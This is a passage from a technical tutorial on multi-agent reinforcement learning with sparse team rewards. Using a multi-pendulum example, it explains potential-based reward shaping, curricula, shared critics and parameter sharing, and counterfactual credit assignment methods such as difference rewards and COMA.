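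This is fairly safe with separate pendulums, because no rod has to come down for another to rise. It is less safe when progress requires a setback. For example, the three pendulums might stand on one light cart, so that swinging up the third rod shakes down the other two. With two rods up and 100 steps left, the team collects 2 per step, or 200 in all, if it leaves them alone. If it tries to raise all three, it collects nothing for 30 steps. It then collects 5 per step for the remaining 70, or 350 in all, with probability p, and nothing otherwise.

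If we ignore discounting, the attempt increases the expected reward only if p is above 57%. Under the original threshold rule, holding two rods gives no reward, so the attempt is worthwhile at any p. A team that is still learning will have a low p, and the per-rod rewards that helped it raise two rods now discourage it from trying for the third. Smaller rewards reduce the problem. At 0.2 per rod, p only needs to exceed 11%.

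Agents may also find ways to collect the same partial reward repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a football-playing agent, rewarded for touching the ball, that learns to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. In the pendulum task, a bonus for *entering* the target band would encourage the same behaviour. An agent would collect the bonus only once if it balanced its rod, but about once a second if it kept the rod spinning.

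In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) observed this behaviour in a team. Their agents moved through a grid and earned a reward of 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint along their route. Some learned to step on and off a waypoint, earning the reward every other step and never reaching their goals. Encouraging more exploration during training reduced the problem but did not remove the incentive.

### Potential-based shaping

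It is possible to pay for progress without creating such incentives, provided that the agents have to pay the money back when they lose the progress. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agents receive, on top of the normal reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the learner uses. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these payments is

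[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and with the same discount. These terms cancel and leave

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agents cannot influence this sum because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

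In the pendulum task, a simple potential is the number of upright rods. With γ = 0.95, the payments are as follows.

| Upright rods before and after | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.95 × 2 − 1 | +0.90 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.95 × 2 − 2 | −0.10 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 2 | −1.05 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 to end of episode | 0 − 2 | −2.00 |

Suppose a team with one rod up raises a second and drops it again. It receives 0.90 and then −1.05, which comes to −0.0975 after discounting. If it had kept one rod up for both steps, it would have received −0.05 twice, which also comes to −0.0975 after discounting, so the team gains nothing by raising and dropping the second rod.

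The totals also match over a complete episode. A team that starts with one rod up, raises a second, holds both for a step and then reaches the end receives 0.90, −0.10 and −2.00, which add up to −1.00 after discounting. A team that keeps one rod up throughout also totals −1.00, so the better team's advantage has to come from the real reward.

Whether the shaping rewards help depends on the algorithm. At any step, the remaining shaping rewards sum to minus the potential of the current state, whatever the agent does next. An algorithm that judges each action by the full discounted return therefore learns nothing new from them. An algorithm that uses the rewards from the next few steps and a critic's estimate of the rest does benefit, because it counts the +0.90 before the critic has learned the value of a second upright rod. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that when the learner stores its estimates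 in a table, shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at Φ.

### Choosing a potential

Counting upright rods rewards an agent for reaching the target band but doesn't guide it during the swing-up. Using the height of each rod's tip would guide the agent earlier, but like the dense angle reward, it discourages the backswing. A potential based on how close the rod's energy is to the energy it needs at the top avoids this problem, because it rises with every well-timed push. However, it requires knowledge of the system that a designer may not have in a harder task.

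Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that small improvements can earn a negative shaping reward. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its present value, which is 5.3% at γ = 0.95. For example, if the potential is the height of a rod's tip above its lowest point, a rod passing the horizontal must be rising faster than about 1 radian per second to avoid a penalty. Staying still brings a larger penalty, so an algorithm that compares the two actions can still tell which is better, but one that has tried only one of them may abandon it.

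The learner's initial value estimates affect how quickly it learns. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best guidance. Learning converged quickly when the initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential so that the shaping rewards fit the initial estimates. In the pendulum task, subtracting 2 from the count of upright rods raises every shaping reward before the end of the episode by 0.10, so holding two rods up no longer brings a penalty. But the team now receives 0.10 per step for having no rods up, and another 2 if the episode ends that way. The totals still cancel, but the shaping rewards may encourage the wrong behavior early in training. Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift is less suitable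 for short episodes and for tasks where it matters how an episode ends.

They also stress that the potential must go to zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, which is how every pendulum episode ends. If the designer forgets this, a team with three rods up keeps a final potential of 3. Discounting makes that bonus negligible at the first of 200 steps, but it is worth 1.8 ten steps before the end. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a designer can improve a poor potential without starting again.

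### Shaping rewards for a team

In a team, each agent can have its own potential. Abboud and Gal recount that earlier work proved this does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the sets of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

The guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. If an effort penalty makes it an equilibrium for no agent to work, it remains one after shaping. The shaping rewards may lead the team away from it during learning, but no agent would gain by being the only one to work.

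Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shaping on a reward very similar to the pendulum team's. Their agents move around a grid with numbered tokens, and each has its own task, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8. Some doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button, so the agents often need each other's help. The team receives 1 when all the tasks are complete and 0 otherwise.

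The researchers describe each errand as an automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. An agent's potential is 0 until it completes its own errand and 1 afterward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent receives 0.99 when it finishes, then loses 0.01 per step while it waits for the others. The researchers note that simply rewarding each agent for its own errand would prevent cooperation. With shaping, an agent that delays its errand to open a door only postpones a reward that it would have lost later anyway.

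They trained teams of two and four agents for 10 million steps, with five random seeds, and tried every combination of their three techniques. Without shaping, none of the policies escaped poor solutions. With shaping and a pretrained encoding of the errands, teams of four completed about 74% of tasks in one layout, and some agents learned to hold doors open for each other. Shaping was not enough on its own. In the two-agent layouts, policies that had to remember their own progress never succeeded more than half the time.

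This is good evidence that shaping can help a team learn from an all-or-nothing reward, though only in a small grid where every agent sees everything. As written, the formula leaves an agent's potential at 1 when the episode ends. If the code does the same, an agent that finishes its errand in a failing team keeps a small bonus, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

A designer without a good potential might try to learn the extra reward from data. Abboud and Gal's system trains a network on pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour to give a higher total to whichever stretch earned more real reward. They tested it on agents that had to reach a series of goals without blocking each other, and gave each agent its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With 16 and 32 agents, the learned reward worked better than either a potential based on distance to the goal or no shaping. It had no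 advantage when the original reward was dense.

The hand-designed potential was probably a weak baseline, because it ignored obstacles when measuring distance on a map where they filled 30% of the cells. The rewards were also delayed rather than rare. If a pendulum team has only ever received zero rewards, every comparison is a tie and the network has nothing to learn from.

### Starting with an easier task

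A designer can keep the final reward unchanged and start with easier tasks that gradually become harder, which is called a curriculum. For the pendulums, the most direct curriculum starts with a wider target band. If the threshold is 1.0 radians instead of 0.2, a rod at a random angle is inside the band 32% of the time, and three rods are all inside it 3.2% of the time. That is 125 times as often as with the 0.2 threshold, because the band is five times as wide for each rod. An untrained team would receive about six rewards per episode instead of one every 20 episodes. With five rods, the same change multiplies the rate by 3,125.

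Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, explain why width matters so much. Their learner chooses a single number and receives a reward for landing near a target. Let d be its starting distance from the target, measured in target widths, where the width includes the learner's own random variation. When d is large, the training time is roughly proportional to

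e^(d²/2) / d²

so starting five widths away instead of three takes on the order of a thousand times as long. With a dense reward, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Curricula accordingly made little difference in the dense case, but in the sparse case they could decide whether the learner succeeded at all.

In this model, more random exploration has the same effect as a wider target. This is unlikely to hold for a pendulum, because random torque removes much of the energy it adds. The model's effort penalty can also create a second resting point, where the learner does nothing. Useful curricula kept the learner away from that point. This suggests that a pendulum team with an effort penalty needs an easy start even more than a team without one.

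The designer then has to narrow the band again without losing the reward. Suppose the team has learned to keep its rods within 1.0 radians, with angles spread evenly over that range. Narrowing the band to 0.8 radians preserves 51% of the joint successes, while going straight to 0.2 preserves only 0.8%, so it makes sense to take small steps and let the success rate recover after each one.

**Starting near the goal** is another option if the simulator can place the rods anywhere. The agents begin with every rod upright, and the designer moves the starting position back as they improve. However, the difficulty increases unevenly. The motor can hold a rod still only within 24° of upright. A rod starting at rest just beyond that angle falls, and the agent has to catch it on the other side after a full swing. If the rod starts less than about 52° from the bottom, even a perfect single swing falls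 short, and the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. These figures follow from the pendulum equation, and a designer could use them to decide where to move the starting position back more slowly.

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies this kind of curriculum to language-model agents and points out that it leaves credit assignment unsolved. Starting all the pendulums upright does not solve this problem either.

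### Raising the number of agents that must succeed

The designer can also start with a lower coupling. Requiring any two of three random rods, instead of all three, raises the success rate from 0.026% to 1.2%. A coupling of one makes success even more frequent but can produce lazy agents, so the designer should raise the coupling before any agent can reliably earn the reward alone. Adding pendulums one at a time avoids the lazy-agent problem. A new agent whose teammates are already competent gets updates nearly as large as if it trained alone.

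*Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, 2019) tested a coupling curriculum on the rover task. The experiment placed 30 rovers near the centre of a square with eight points of interest around its edge and set the coupling to six. For each observed point, the score increased by the point's value divided by the closest distance any rover reached while observing it.

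The rovers were trained by evolution, with a population of 50 small neural networks for each. One curriculum raised the coupling from 1 to 6, spending 250 generations on each of the first two levels and 500 on each of the next three. Another kept the coupling at 6 but began with a square a fifth of the final size and enlarged it every 500 generations. The results are averages over 50 trials.

| Training | Team reward | Difference reward |
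|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0 | 0 |
| Rising coupling | 9 | 14 |
| Growing square | 10 | 14 |

The difference reward isolates one agent's effect on the team score, and it clearly helped once the team was succeeding. Without a curriculum it was as useless as the plain team reward, because a team that scores zero usually still scores zero with one rover removed. Shrinking the square worked about as well as lowering the coupling, so the rovers did not need an easier rule for success as long as they were together at the right places more often.

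Rockefeller and colleagues wrote their schedules by hand. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) automated the choice of training tasks in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*. Their algorithm keeps a collection of tasks, defined by starting positions and goals, and sorts them by how often the current policy succeeds. It trains mostly on tasks with intermediate success rates. When the team masters a task, the algorithm creates new ones close to it, in a direction away from those already solved. It also increases the number of agents, often by doubling it, and mixes the smaller and larger teams during the change. Switching abruptly to the larger team caused a marked drop in performance.

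In one test, the agents had to occupy landmarks and earned a positive reward only when they had covered all of them. The algorithm reached 98% coverage with 100 agents, compared with 89% for an earlier method that used dense rewards. But coverage is a more lenient measure than joint success. If each of 100 landmarks had an independent 98% chance of being occupied, all 100 would be occupied only 13% of the time.

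In a second test, which gives clearer evidence, two agents had to lock two boxes and return to where they started, with one reward for locking both boxes and another for finishing. The algorithm succeeded 97% of the time. A curriculum that only moved the start away from the goal succeeded 5% of the time, and the other methods less than 2%. The algorithm also succeeded 97% of the time with four agents and four boxes. All these agents shared one policy. The method needs a simulator that can create any starting position and reject impossible ones. On a map with narrow gaps between obstacles, turning off the check for impossible positions reduced coverage from 97% to zero.

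Later work also automates the choice of tasks. *CCL* (2025) evolves intermediate tasks alongside the agents and argues that, when the reward is shared, these tasks must account for what each agent needs to learn.

### Evolving teams while training individual skills

The rover example with two points showed that a dense local reward can teach useful skills and still lead to the wrong joint behaviour. Adding the team reward to the local reward does not necessarily fix this. Khadka and colleagues tried a wide range of weights for the team reward in a task where several rovers had to observe a point together, and none of the weights worked. When each observation required three rovers (a coupling of three), the agents learned to find and reach points of interest but did not travel in groups.

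MERL keeps the sparse team reward and the dense local rewards separate. It maintains a population of ten complete teams and scores each one by the team reward over whole episodes. The best teams survive, and the algorithm mixes and randomly alters their networks to produce the next generation. Meanwhile, a gradient-based learner trains another team using only the local rewards, and it also learns from the experience that the evolving teams collect. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the weakest team in the population with a copy of the gradient-trained team.

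Selection then keeps the new skills only if they help a team. If agents that chase the nearest point do badly together, their descendants die out, while an altered version that happens to send several rovers to the same point scores well and spreads. Evolution alone would struggle at the start, as any other method would, because selection has no basis for favoring one team when all of them score zero. The local reward makes the first success more likely by producing rovers that can at least navigate.

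Khadka and colleagues tested couplings of 1, 3 and 7. They compared the methods by the total number of steps all teams took, so MERL had no hidden advantage from its population. MERL did better than the alternatives at every coupling, while the gradient methods got worse quickly beyond 3. In one illustrated run with a coupling of 3, the rovers formed two groups of three and observed three of the four points.

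MERL's benefit depends on how well the skills learned from local rewards suit the team's task. In a game where agents had to reach a target while an opponent pushed them away, evolution discarded almost every team that the gradient learner supplied, and evolution alone did slightly better than MERL. For separate pendulums, the local and team goals agree so closely that the evolutionary half would add computation but little benefit.

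*Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists four successors to MERL. NS-MERL adds a further incentive to explore and again uses the rover task. CEMARL replaces the genetic algorithm with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new candidates from a distribution fitted to the best ones so far. Both keep the dense local reward alongside the sparse team reward. EMARL, applied to a flocking task, and RACE, applied to combat and robot-control benchmarks, use only team rewards. They can therefore be used where individual progress can't be measured, but they lack the local reward that let MERL's untrained agents learn before their first joint success.

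## Choosing what the learners share during training

After settling the reward and the order of the tasks, the engineer decides what the learners will share. The table shows the main arrangements for a team of N agents.

| Arrangement | Needed in training | Needed at run time | Cost as the team grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Every observation and action | Every observation, and a link to every motor | Combinations of actions multiply |
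| Independent learners | Own observation, team reward | Own observation | One policy and one critic per agent |
| Shared critic | Every observation, sometimes every action | Own observation | The critic's input grows with N |
| Shared parameters | Observations and actions of the same form | Own observation, a copy of the network | The network stays the same size |
| Shared experience | Every agent's observations, actions and rewards | Own observation | Training work grows with up to N² |

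Many published systems combine a shared critic with shared parameters. These arrangements mainly affect how well the team learns from joint successes once it has some, and do little to bring about the first one.

### One controller for the whole team

A single controller takes in the angle and speed of every rod and outputs every torque. If it chooses from a list of joint actions, the list soon becomes unmanageable as pendulums are added. With three torque levels per motor, three pendulums have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049.

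Giving the network a separate output for each motor avoids listing every combination of motor actions, but loses some coordination. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The best pair of actions earns 11, but the team can lose 30 if only one agent chooses its part of that pair. Controllers that chose both actions jointly always found the best pair. The controller with separate outputs always ended up choosing a safer pair that earns 7, and methods with separate policies and a shared critic usually did no better.

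The pendulum task has no such trap, because a teammate's failure only means a missed reward. A second experiment by Bhustali and colleagues is closer to the pendulum task. Four agents each maintained one component of a machine. When the machine needed all four components, the decentralised methods cost on average only 0.3% more than a near-optimal central plan. When any one component was enough, the gap was 10.3%, because the agents then had to settle which components to neglect. The agents incurred costs at every step, including a charge for the calculated risk of failure, so they always had a signal to learn from. This suggests that separate policies lose little when every agent must succeed, and that the pendulum task is hard because its reward is rare.

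### Independent learners and the moving target

At the other extreme, each agent trains its own policy and critic from its own observations and the team reward. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, but it suffers from the moving-target problem. An agent's teammates are learning too, so the results of its actions change even when its own behaviour does not, as if the environment itself had changed. Lowe and colleagues point out that this also makes stored experience misleading, because it was collected when the teammates behaved differently.

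In the pendulum task, the teammates' skill changes only the reward. An upright rod earns about 200 times as much with two teammates that are each upright 90% of the time as with two untrained ones. Being upright is better than being fallen in both cases, so the right behaviour stays the same.

Individual updates can still move a policy in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent's critic has learned to predict a reward of about 4 per step when the agent's own rod is up, and a teammate then drops its rod. The reward falls to 0, so the advantage for that step is about −4, and the algorithm makes a good balancing torque less likely.

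The problem is worse when the agents act on the same object. In *Deep Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Control*, Köpf, Tesfazgi and colleagues (2019) had two agents push one cart with a pole balanced on it. One agent's reward depended on the pole's angle and the other's on the cart's position. With the chosen settings, ordinary learners never stabilised the pole, but they succeeded after the researchers combined three changes: favouring recent experience, adding simulated experience in which the partner's force was zero, and making each agent learn more from steps where it had supplied more of the force.

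### Learning a model of the partner

An agent can also learn to predict what its partner will do. Köpf, Nitsch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Partner Approximating Learners (PAL)* on a single pendulum that two agents moved together. Each agent knew the pendulum's physics and observed its partner's torque one step late. It fitted a small network to those torques, then practised in an internal simulation of the pendulum and the partner.

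Two ordinary learners first swung the rod up after about 1,220 seconds and could not hold it steadily. Learners with partner models and internal simulation first swung it up after about 70 seconds, but that counts only time on the main pendulum. The published settings appear to give each agent 10 seconds of simulated practice for every 0.1 seconds of that time, or about 7,000 seconds.

A third pair of agents practised in simulation without a partner model. They also swung the rod up much sooner than the ordinary learners, so simulation accounts for part of the improvement. But they could not keep the rod upright for long, presumably because each agent corrected the whole error, so together they overcorrected. They averaged −61.8 reward per second over the first 300 seconds, compared with −36.8 for the agents with partner models.

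This experiment tests the effect of partners but not of sparse rewards, because both agents received a dense reward that penalised angle, speed and effort at every step. In the multi-pendulum task, a partner model would help little, because a teammate's torque never moves the agent's own rod.

### A critic that takes in every action

The algorithm that Lowe and colleagues introduced, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), deals with the moving target by giving the critic every agent's observation and action. Training repeats these steps:

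1. The agents act, with some random exploration, and the algorithm stores every observation, every action and the reward.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target for the critic, y = r + γQ′(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N). Here r is the reward, x′ contains the next observations, and the a′ are the actions that slowly updated copies of the policies would choose next. Q′ is a similar copy of the critic.
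3. It moves the critic's estimate towards y.
4. For each agent, it calculates how the estimate would change if that agent's action changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. It then shifts the agent's policy in the direction that raises the estimate.

When the critic receives every agent's action, the likely next state no longer depends on the teammates' policies. A stored step therefore remains a valid example of what those actions do, even after the teammates' policies change. The long-term value still depends on how the teammates will behave, so the target uses recent policies.

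In the pendulum task, suppose that when an agent's rod is up, both teammates' rods are also up on 81% of steps. The reward is 5 on those steps and 0 on the rest. A critic that observes only this agent's rod has to average over these rewards, which have a standard deviation of about 2. Giving the critic all the angles removes this noise, because the angles determine the reward exactly.

Each pendulum adds four numbers to the critic's input: two for the position of the rod's tip, one for its speed and one for the torque. MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent so that agents can have different rewards, but a team with a single reward needs only one critic.

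None of this helps while every reward is zero, because the targets then contain only the critic's discounted estimates, which shrink towards zero for every combination of torques. Without a slope in those estimates, step 4 gives the policies no direction. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that MADDPG scored zero on two sparse warehouse tasks, although it matched the best method at catching prey.

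After a first success, MADDPG's store of experience becomes an advantage, since the algorithm can learn from the same rare +5 many times.

### One advantage for every agent

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) uses its critic more simply. The critic predicts the team's return from the whole state, and every agent gets the same advantage, A. Each policy then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

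where ρ is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely. This prevents one lucky episode from rewriting a policy. It also limits what the team learns from a rare success, because MAPPO discards each batch after a few updates.

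The shared critic corrects the misplaced blame described above. When a teammate's rod is already down, the critic predicts a low return, so the agents still balancing their rods get an advantage near zero despite the zero reward. But when one agent tips its rod over, the predicted return drops and *all* the agents get the same negative advantage. MAPPO relies on averaging over many episodes to identify which agent's torque caused the fall. As long as every reward is zero, the critic learns to predict zero and the advantages vanish.

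The independent version, IPPO, gives each agent a critic that uses only local information. IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios on the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), but in the board game of *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and earned higher returns. A critic with more information has more to learn, and it can generalise badly from a few successes.

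### Simple and elaborate methods on sparse tasks

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms on cooperative tasks, including MAPPO and MAA2C, a similar method without MAPPO's clipping. The table gives average scores on some of the sparse tasks. In foraging, several agents may have to collect an item together, and the score is the fraction of items collected. In the warehouse, the score reflects completed deliveries.

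| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | Best of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 11 × 11 grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Foraging, 5 agents, 20 × 20 grid | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Foraging, 8 agents, 25 × 25 grid | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Warehouse, 2 agents, tiny | 2.25 | 2.91 | 6.58 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, tiny | 6.87 | 17.1 | 27.85 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, small | 1.38 | 4.14 | 9.69 |

The simple methods clearly beat the elaborate ones on the larger foraging tasks but lost to them on the warehouse tasks. The last column makes the elaborate methods look better than any one of them was, because a different one came first in each of the three warehouse tasks. HAPPO, which came first in the small warehouse, scored zero on all three foraging tasks in the table.

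Methods designed for exploration mostly did badly. Two of them, MASER and EMC, use the critic's values to guide exploration. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute both methods' failures to the rarity of positive rewards, which left those values uninformative. EMC also took 19 days to train on the warehouse tasks, compared with 9 hours for MAA2C.

The researchers did little tuning, which may have hurt some methods more than others. QMIX, which builds the team's value from per-agent values, scored almost nothing in their warehouses. But *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), a small study of an easier version of the task, reports a score of 3.25 for QMIX and at most 0.38 for IPPO. In that study, QMIX with its default settings had learned nothing after two million steps.

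*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses a reward closer to the pendulum team's, with 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Both IPPO and MAPPO performed poorly with it. MAPPO and MAA2C are still sensible first choices because they need little compute and are often competitive, but neither solves the problem of finding the first reward.

### One network for all the agents

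With shared parameters, every agent runs a copy of the same policy network on its own observations. This suits identical pendulums because the best torque for a given angle and speed is the same for each one. Each step of a ten-pendulum team gives the network ten examples of the same problem, and anything it learns from one pendulum applies to the others.

Sharing also speeds up learning from a threshold reward. If every rod is up with the same probability p, the expected reward per step is 5p^N, and its gradient is

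5N × p^(N−1) × ∇p

which is N times the gradient that each separate agent would get. In the small model of learning time used earlier, a team of three with separate parameters needed 48 times as long as a lone agent. With shared parameters and the same step size, it needs 16 times as long.

Sharing one network may also bring the first success sooner. Suppose one random starting network in ten keeps a rod up 28% of the time and the others 4%, for an average of 6.4%. Averaged over many starts, three agents with separate networks keep all three rods up on 0.026% of steps. Three copies of one network do so on 0.22%, because a network that starts out better at balancing one rod is better at balancing all three. Nearly all of this gain comes from the best tenth of starts, so it makes sense to try several short runs with different random seeds.

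Agents with shared parameters can still behave differently if their inputs differ. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), copies of one network pursue different targets because each receives its own target as an input. *MASQ* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the four legs of a walking robot as agents with one policy network and a shared critic. Each leg's input includes an identity number and a timing signal for its place in the gait. In simulation, the robot learned faster than with a single-agent method, though its reward was dense. Identical pendulums don't need identity numbers, but pendulums of different lengths could use their length as an input.

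Sharing parameters hurts performance when agents need different skills. *Prism* (2026) reports that separate networks outperformed a fully shared one when the agents controlled different parts of a simulated body, such as the front and hind legs. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where agents design different parts of an RNA molecule, sharing made results slightly worse. The effect of sharing also depends on the training algorithm. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) found that HAPPO, which updates agents one after another, was unstable with shared parameters.

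### Separate networks that share experience

Agents can learn from each other's experience and still keep separate policies. In the method of Christianos and colleagues, each agent trains on its own steps and on those of every teammate. When agent i learns from a step by agent k, the algorithm multiplies the policy update by

πᵢ(a | o) / πₖ(a | o)

where o is agent k's observation and a is its action. If agent k chose the action with probability 0.2 and agent i would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the update counts half.

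With four robots in the larger warehouse, agents that shared experience scored 24.0, compared with 13.8 for independent learners and 9.5 for agents that shared a single policy. Of these three methods, only shared experience succeeded on the prey task, which required at least two of the three predators to be next to the prey. Sharing experience added less than 3% to the running time, although these teams were small. In a combat game with sparse rewards, agents did not learn to win with any method, and those that shared experience learned to run away.

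Christianos and colleagues think the method works partly because the agents improve at similar rates. Independent learners often improved one at a time, and the leader could hold the others back. Uneven progress is especially harmful with a threshold reward. If three agents must all succeed and each does so half the time, the team succeeds 12.5% of the time. If their success rates are 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is the same but the team succeeds only 4.5% of the time.

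Most rewards in these experiments were for individual agents, so the results may not carry over fully to a team reward. The researchers also argue that the single shared policy did badly because it kept the agents from developing different behaviours, a problem that doesn't apply to separate pendulums. A pendulum team can get the same pooled experience from shared parameters, with less computation and no need to reweight the updates.

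### A decision procedure

1. Run the untrained team and count the episodes that contain a reward. If there are almost none, change the reward or start with easier tasks before comparing algorithms.
2. If the agents have the same kind of observations, the same actions and the same job, give them one policy network. If they need different skills, use separate networks, and try shared experience if their observations have the same form.
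3. If the simulator can supply the full state, add one shared critic and start with MAPPO or MAA2C. Try local critics as well, since they need little extra work and sometimes do better.
4. Use a single controller only for a small team with reliable communication, where the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment.
5. If the team receives rewards regularly but stops improving, try a method that estimates each agent's contribution separately.

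## Assigning credit by asking what would have happened without an agent

Once a team earns rewards regularly, better credit assignment can help it improve. One approach compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had been absent or had acted differently while its teammates' actions stayed the same. This comparison turns one team reward into a separate learning signal for each agent.

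### The difference reward

For agent i, the difference reward is

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

where R is the team reward and a is the joint action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trace the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2002. The default can be any fixed action, such as leaving the motor off. Some versions remove the agent from the calculation altogether.

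When agent i raises its difference reward, it also raises the team reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does. Suppose the team reward is 8 and would have been 5 if agent i had taken the default action, so Dᵢ is 3. If the agent switches to an action that raises Dᵢ to 4 while its teammates act as before, the subtracted 5 stays the same, so the team reward rises to 9.

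The difference reward also removes noise from teammates when the shared reward is a sum of the agents' contributions. Suppose three pendulum agents share the sum of their dense rewards. One agent raises its rod from the bottom to the horizontal, which improves its part of the sum from −9.87 to −2.47, while a teammate lets an almost upright rod fall to the bottom, which lowers the sum by 9.81. The shared reward drops by 2.41, even though the first agent improved. In the first agent's difference reward, the teammates' rewards appear in both terms and cancel. If the default is a hanging rod, that difference reward rises from 0 to 7.40.

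The designer needs either the formula for the reward or a simulator that can replay the situation without the agent to calculate the subtracted term. If the agents affect one another physically, as the drones carrying a shared load do, each agent needs its own extra simulation. The calculation is easy for separate pendulums because removing one agent doesn't change how the other rods move.

For this task, counting the agent's rod as hanging down is a more useful default than turning off the pendulum's motor for one step. Turning off the motor changes the rod's angle by at most 0.015 radians by the end of that step, so it would almost never change whether the team receives the +5.

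### Averaging over an agent's alternatives

Foerster and colleagues avoid both the extra simulations and the choice of default with an algorithm called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. It trains a shared critic, Q(s, a), to estimate the team's return from the state and everyone's actions. Agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | τᵢ) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

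where the sum covers every action b that the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take it. The teammates' actions stay fixed.

Suppose a pendulum agent pushes left with probability 0.2, leaves the motor off with probability 0.5 and pushes right with probability 0.3. Given its teammates' torques, the critic estimates returns of 60, 40 and 50 for these actions. Their weighted average is 47, so the advantages are +13 for pushing left, −7 for leaving the motor off and +3 for pushing right. If a teammate's mistake lowers all three estimates by 30, these advantages don't change. If all agents shared a single advantage, the mistake would lower the advantage used to train this agent too.

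With a threshold reward, by contrast, a teammate's failure tends to *multiply* the estimates by a small number. If the failure cuts them to 6, 4 and 5, the advantage of pushing left falls from 13 to 1.3.

The subtracted average does not depend on which action the agent took, so it does not change the expected policy update. It also takes little computation, because the critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent i's actions. With ten pendulums and three torque levels, the critic needs three outputs instead of the 59,049 it would need to have one for each joint action. For continuous torques, the algorithm has to estimate the average by sampling or use a policy and critic that give a formula for it.

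In StarCraft combat where each unit saw only a small area, COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods that trained policies with critics. Its best teams were competitive with central controllers that observed the whole battlefield.

### Using the reward function directly

COMA depends on a critic that can judge actions the agents rarely take. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, proposed an alternative called Dr.Reinforce, which applies the same averaging to the reward function:

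Dᵢ = R(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) × R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

The algorithm replaces the return with the discounted sum of these differences from the current step to the end of the episode. If the designer doesn't have the reward function, a second version trains a network to predict the reward from the state and joint action. This is easier than training COMA's critic because each observed reward is a fixed target, while the critic's targets depend partly on its own changing estimates.

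The researchers tested both versions on two grid tasks with teams of three, five and eight agents, using 30 runs for each. In one task, the agents had to spread out over landmarks, and the reward depended on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. Both versions beat COMA and the other learning algorithms at every team size, but their lead narrowed as the teams grew.

The other task rewarded the team for keeping a moving prey within one cell of a predator. Here COMA did worse than a method with a similar critic but no counterfactual comparison. Castellini and colleagues attribute this to errors in COMA's critic, which has to make several estimates for every update. Ordinary policy gradients almost matched Dr.Reinforce, probably because each predator could help the team by learning to chase the prey. A more elaborate signal may therefore bring little benefit, which is a reason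 to include the plain team reward in any comparison.

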